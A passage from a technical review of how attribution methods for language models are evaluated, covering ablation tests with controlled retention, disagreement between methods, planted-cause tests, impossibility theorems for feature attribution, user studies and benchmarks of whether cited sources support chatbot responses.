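The necessity version reverses the probabilities, so that high-scored tokens are the likeliest to go, and reports D / D₀.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this test. A method whose scores are high on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the necessity test, so it can do well on both without picking better words. On film reviews from IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most of the gradient methods kept around 20. Random scores ranked second of the eight methods on sufficiency.

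Their remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average equals a target π:

(s₁^α + … + sₙ^α) / n = π

Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04. The first would keep 2.4 words on average and the second 0.88. To keep 40 per cent of the words on average, the first method needs α = 2, which gives 0.64, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16. The second needs α = 0.5, which gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Both now keep 1.6 words on average, and neither method's ranking has changed. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 per cent and use the area under the curve as the final score.

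The control nearly reverses the ranking of methods on IMDb. The original scores in the table come from Llama, and the controlled ranks come from Llama and Mistral. All ranks are out of the same eight methods, six of which are in the table.

| Method | Words kept, original test | Original sufficiency | Original rank | Ranks on the two models with equal retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 1 | 3 and 5 |
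| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 2 | 8 and 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 3 | 4 and 7 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 6 | 6 and 3 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 7 | 1 and 2 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 8 | 2 and 1 |

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, lost first place on this measure, which makes the correction more convincing. The change in ranking also means published comparisons based on the original test may need redoing.

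Equal retention does not establish which method is best. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words badly. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, random scores beat three of the seven attribution methods on IMDb, even with the control. The zeroed vectors are still unlike real text. The power α also changes the scores, so the test evaluates adjusted versions of the scores a user would see.

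Whether the model recomputes its attention weights after words are removed matters almost as much. A transformer normally does, so the result reflects both the loss of the words' content and the redistribution of attention. Huang and Chan also ran the test with the weights frozen at their original values. Grad-ELLM had ranked first on average necessity for both models, but with frozen attention it stayed first on one and fell to seventh of nine on the other.

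### When methods disagree

Different methods often pick different sources for the same response. Rezaee and colleagues compared several methods on short biographies that Llama-3.1-8B had written from lists of facts. For each pair of methods, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the first method's top sentence was among the two that the second method scored highest.

| Top sentence chosen by | Leave-one-out | LIME with probabilities | Attention, last layer | Attention rollout | Gradient × input |
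|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | – | 63 | 32 | 13 | 26 |
| LIME with probabilities | 76 | – | 36 | 17 | 21 |
| Attention, last layer | 43 | 37 | – | 91 | 29 |
| Attention rollout | 12 | 12 | 76 | – | 31 |
| Gradient × input | 25 | 20 | 23 | 16 | – |

The prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so a sentence picked at random would be one of the top two about 13 per cent of the time. Attention rollout and leave-one-out did no better. The two methods that delete text mostly agreed with each other, as did the two that use attention.

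Some disagreement between methods is legitimate because they measure different things. Leave-one-out and Shapley values, for example, should differ when two turns contain the same fact. But attention rollout and leave-one-out are both used to identify the important sentences, and a developer who ran only one of them would not know that the other selected different sentences.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an attribution is right. When Rezaee and colleagues asked Llama and Gemma which facts had influenced a biography, one model's top choice was among the other's top choices in about 80 per cent of cases. Yet the facts they chose did worse in the main ablation test on Llama than those chosen by the text-only version of LIME, which agreed with either model only about half the time. Llama and Gemma probably agree because they select facts by similar standards of plausibility.

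The ablation test cannot easily settle such disputes, because its result depends on how it compares the new text with the old. Rezaee and colleagues used three measures: whether the new biography logically supports the original sentence, how similar their sentence vectors are, and how likely the original sentence is given the remaining facts. Simple word matching between facts and biography ranked sixth of eight methods on logical support, second on vector similarity and first on likelihood. Llama's own account of which facts it had used scored positive on logical support and negative on the other two.

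They prefer the first measure because the third favours methods that optimise token probabilities. That is a good reason, but the first measure does not hold the number of selected facts equal, so the flaw that Huang and Chan describe may affect it. Random selection resulted in −0.24, when a fair comparison should put it near zero. The random scores were deliberately sparse, so they probably kept very few facts and left nearly all the others in place.

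### Planted causes

Researchers can test an attribution method by creating a cause themselves, so that they know what the method should find. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SOCRAT this way on an English–French translation system. They found about 6,000 informal French sentences, such as those using "tu" for "you", and put "However" in front of each English translation. They then trained the system on these pairs and a million others whose English did not contain "however". In this data, "However" always appeared with informal French, although the word has nothing to do with formality.

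The researchers then had the system translate "However, you might think this is good". The French began "Tu peux penser", which looks unremarkable. Using 50 altered versions of the sentence, SOCRAT found a strong link from "However" to "tu" and "peux". It found no link between "you" and a second "tu" later in the sentence, though a reader would expect one. When the researchers removed "However", the system switched to formal French, which confirmed that the planted word had affected the translation.

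That last check is essential because a model may not use a pattern in its training data, in which case a good method should not report it. However, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe only one sentence in detail and do not report how often SOCRAT missed the planted link or found false ones. A word that perfectly predicts the register is also much easier to detect than the many weak influences on a typical conversational reply.

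SOCRAT was also applied to Microsoft's commercial translation system, where it found strong links between words such as "charming" and the feminine French for "dancer". The links could well reflect a real bias, but nobody had planted it, so the result can't show whether SOCRAT was right.

An earlier test of SOCRAT, on a pronunciation dictionary, seems to be another case where the cause is known. The dictionary has about 130,000 entries, such as "vowels" with the sounds V, AW, AH, L and Z. SOCRAT was given only the entries for the original word and similarly spelled words, and had to work out which letters go with which sounds. The researchers checked its links against 100 words they had matched by hand. Because the altered inputs were all real words, the test avoided unnatural text.

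However, the "model" in this test was a lookup table that returns the stored sounds for a whole word without converting individual letters into sounds. The hand-made matches describe English spelling, not how the table works. The test therefore shows that SOCRAT can recover a sensible pattern from examples, but not that it can recover the process a model uses to produce its output.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues later developed a general procedure for testing attribution methods on text classifiers by planting known causes, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They added artificial cues to the training data that gave away the correct label, then measured how highly each attribution method ranked the cues. Some of the most popular versions of standard methods did badly even on the simplest cues. The researchers recommend repeating the procedure for every new combination of model and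 task, since a method that works on one may fail on another.

More recent tests often plant the cue in the conversation, which requires no retraining. For example, Zhou and colleagues added suggested answers to questions, and ContextCite traced hidden instructions. Reruns or obvious changes in the response show when the cue has worked. Khan and Bhuyan instead planted four words that left the answer unchanged but attracted the citation, which tests whether a method can attribute an answer to text that had no effect on it. A method needs both kinds of test, because one that always picks unusual text would find every planted cause but also wrongly pick every decoy.

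### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that scores from complete and linear attribution methods can be no better than guessing for predicting how a model behaves near a given input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, the model's scores are the sums of theirs. Shapley values and integrated gradients, which are both widely used, have both properties.

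Suppose that a user wants to know whether a small increase in one input would raise the output, and answers yes or no from the score. Sensitivity is the share of true yes cases that the rule gets right, and specificity is the share of true no cases. The theorem states that, in the worst case,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves 1, as does always answering yes.

When a model f has a single input that rises from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1, completeness requires the input's attribution score to be f(1) − f(0). This score is the same whether f is rising, flat or falling at 1. A neural network can have any of these shapes, so we can't tell from the score alone which one it has.

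The theorems deal with numerical inputs, but a similar gap appears when the inputs are words that are either present or absent. Here are three invented models that respond to the two turns about the vegetarian guest. The first has the log-probabilities from the original example.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither turn | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Either turn alone | −1.2 | −4.8 | −0.5 |
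| Both turns | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Shapley value of each turn | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Change when one turn goes | −0.2 | −3.8 | +0.5 |

Each turn has the same Shapley value in models A, B and C. Deleting one turn barely changes the response's probability in A, reduces it almost to zero in B and increases it in C. More computation would not reveal these differences, because the Shapley values are already exact.

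The result holds only if the class of possible models is rich enough to include such different shapes and the user knows nothing else about the model. If the model were known to be linear, its scores would reveal the slopes directly. The result also applies only to questions about behaviour near the input, whereas the baseline may be far away.

The theorem does not cover methods whose scores need not add up to the total, such as leave-one-out and ContextCite. These methods may still be unreliable, although leave-one-out does measure the change in the last row of the table. When a user has a concrete question, running the model on the relevant inputs can answer it better than a general-purpose score, and Bilodeau and colleagues make a similar recommendation.

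### People who use the explanations

Attribution is meant for people, so some studies test whether it helps them. Tuan and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk only the highest-scoring 20 per cent of the tokens in a message, then asked them to choose the right reply from four candidates and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The candidates were the human reply from the dataset, two random replies from other dialogues, and one reply from another turn of the same dialogue. The study used 200 conversations, with three workers for each combination of method and conversation.

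| Method | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03% | 3.35 |
| Shapley without the usual weights | 53.65% | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97% | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37% | 3.26 |
| Gradient | 42.52% | 2.97 |
| Random tokens | 36.15% | 3.00 |
| Attention | 34.75% | 2.81 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. Random tokens did better because even a few words can reveal the topic. The tokens with the highest attention weights were no more useful than random ones.

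With 600 answers per method, differences of up to about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. LERG_S is therefore clearly better than LIME, but its lead over the unweighted Shapley method could be noise, although Tuan and colleagues describe it as significant. LERG_L's lead over LIME could also be noise.

Two of the three wrong candidates came from other dialogues, so a worker who recognised the topic could usually rule them out. Guessing between the remaining two would then give 50 per cent accuracy. The best result, 56 per cent, might mostly show that LERG_S picks words that reveal the topic.

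This is a test of plausibility. The workers had to find the reply that a person had written, and the dialogue model's own response was not among the options. A program that highlighted rare nouns without using the model might do well, so the result can't show that the model relied on the highlighted words. It still has some value to a developer, since a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can interpret it.

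Asking people to predict the model's output comes closer to testing whether they understand the model. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a chat interface through which users can question classifiers that label dialogue turns, answer yes-or-no questions or detect hate speech. In one study, participants saw an input and a series of explanations, and guessed which label the classifier had chosen.

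| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when users found it helpful | Share of users' ratings that were "helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | 94.7% | 100.0% | 68.4% |
| Word importance | 91.4% | 93.1% | 82.9% |
| Similar training examples | 88.5% | 87.5% | 61.5% |
| Changed input meant to flip the label | 85.0% | 80.0% | 25.0% |

The written rationales are the clearest case of an explanation that predicts an output without describing how the model reached it, even though they look best. A separate language model wrote them to justify the classifier's label, without access to its computation. A rationale such as "the text includes multiple insults" practically states the label. The word-importance scores came from integrated gradients, so they at least depended on the classifier.

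The study had only six participants, four of whom had co-written the paper, and each received nine examples. Nobody guessed without seeing an explanation, so it is unclear how much any of the explanations helped. Participants usually looked at about four explanations before deciding, which makes it hard to credit a correct guess to any one of them.

Feldhus and colleagues report that some explanations created false trust, because users found them helpful and then guessed wrong. For the changed inputs, the percentages are consistent with 20 ratings, five of them "helpful", and one wrong guess among those five. This shows that false trust can happen, but five ratings are too few to estimate how often. The participants also only had to choose between a few labels. Predicting a free-form reply would be much harder, and the researcher would first have to decide how close a prediction must be to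 count as correct.

### Sources that support a response

Users of current chatbots are more likely to see links and quoted documents than scores for individual words. The usual test is whether the document supports the response. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, introduced the BEGIN benchmark for this purpose. It contains about 12,000 responses from four dialogue models, each of which had received a short text and the previous turn. Three annotators gave each response one of three labels, and the majority decided:

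- **Fully attributable** (23.5 per cent): the text supports everything in the response.
- **Not attributable** (70.1 per cent): the text fails to support at least some of it, even if it is true.
- **Generic** (6.4 per cent): the response is too vague to convey new information, such as "I don't know about that".

These labels are not reliable evidence of what caused a response. In one example, the text stated that Ringo Starr, George Carlin and Alec Baldwin had narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and separately mentioned Pokémon. The model responded that Ringo Starr had created Pokémon and George Carlin had directed it. The annotators' guidelines correctly classify this response as "not attributable". Yet the names almost certainly came from the text, so a causal method should give the sentence about the narrators a high score.

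The high share of unsupported responses partly reflects the training data. Later analyses found that more than 60 per cent of the human replies in the dialogue collections were unsupported, since people like to add opinions and personal stories. CTRL-DIALOG, a model designed to stay close to the source, produced unsupported responses only 30.8 per cent of the time.

Dziri and colleagues used the labels to test eight automatic measures of support. On average, unsupported responses that reused phrases from the text scored higher than supported responses that paraphrased it. The best classifier reached an F1 score of only 46 per cent, while individual annotators agreed with the majority label over 95 per cent of the time. The measures also did worse on longer texts, which is a problem for systems that answer from several web pages. The classifiers were small by today's standards, so a current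 language model would probably do much better.

Recent experiments suggest that users often respond more to the presence of sources than to their content. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, though perhaps partly because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

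The pattern also appears outside controlled experiments. In 2025, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues released *Search Arena*, a collection of more than 24,000 conversations in which users compared chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer responses with more citations, including citations that did not support the statements they accompanied.

Sources can still help people avoid mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants. Participants relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. When sources were provided, participants relied less on wrong answers. The benefit presumably comes from giving users something to check, so a citation added after the answer was determined could help just as much. A good result in such a study is therefore no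 evidence that the chatbot used the sources it cited.
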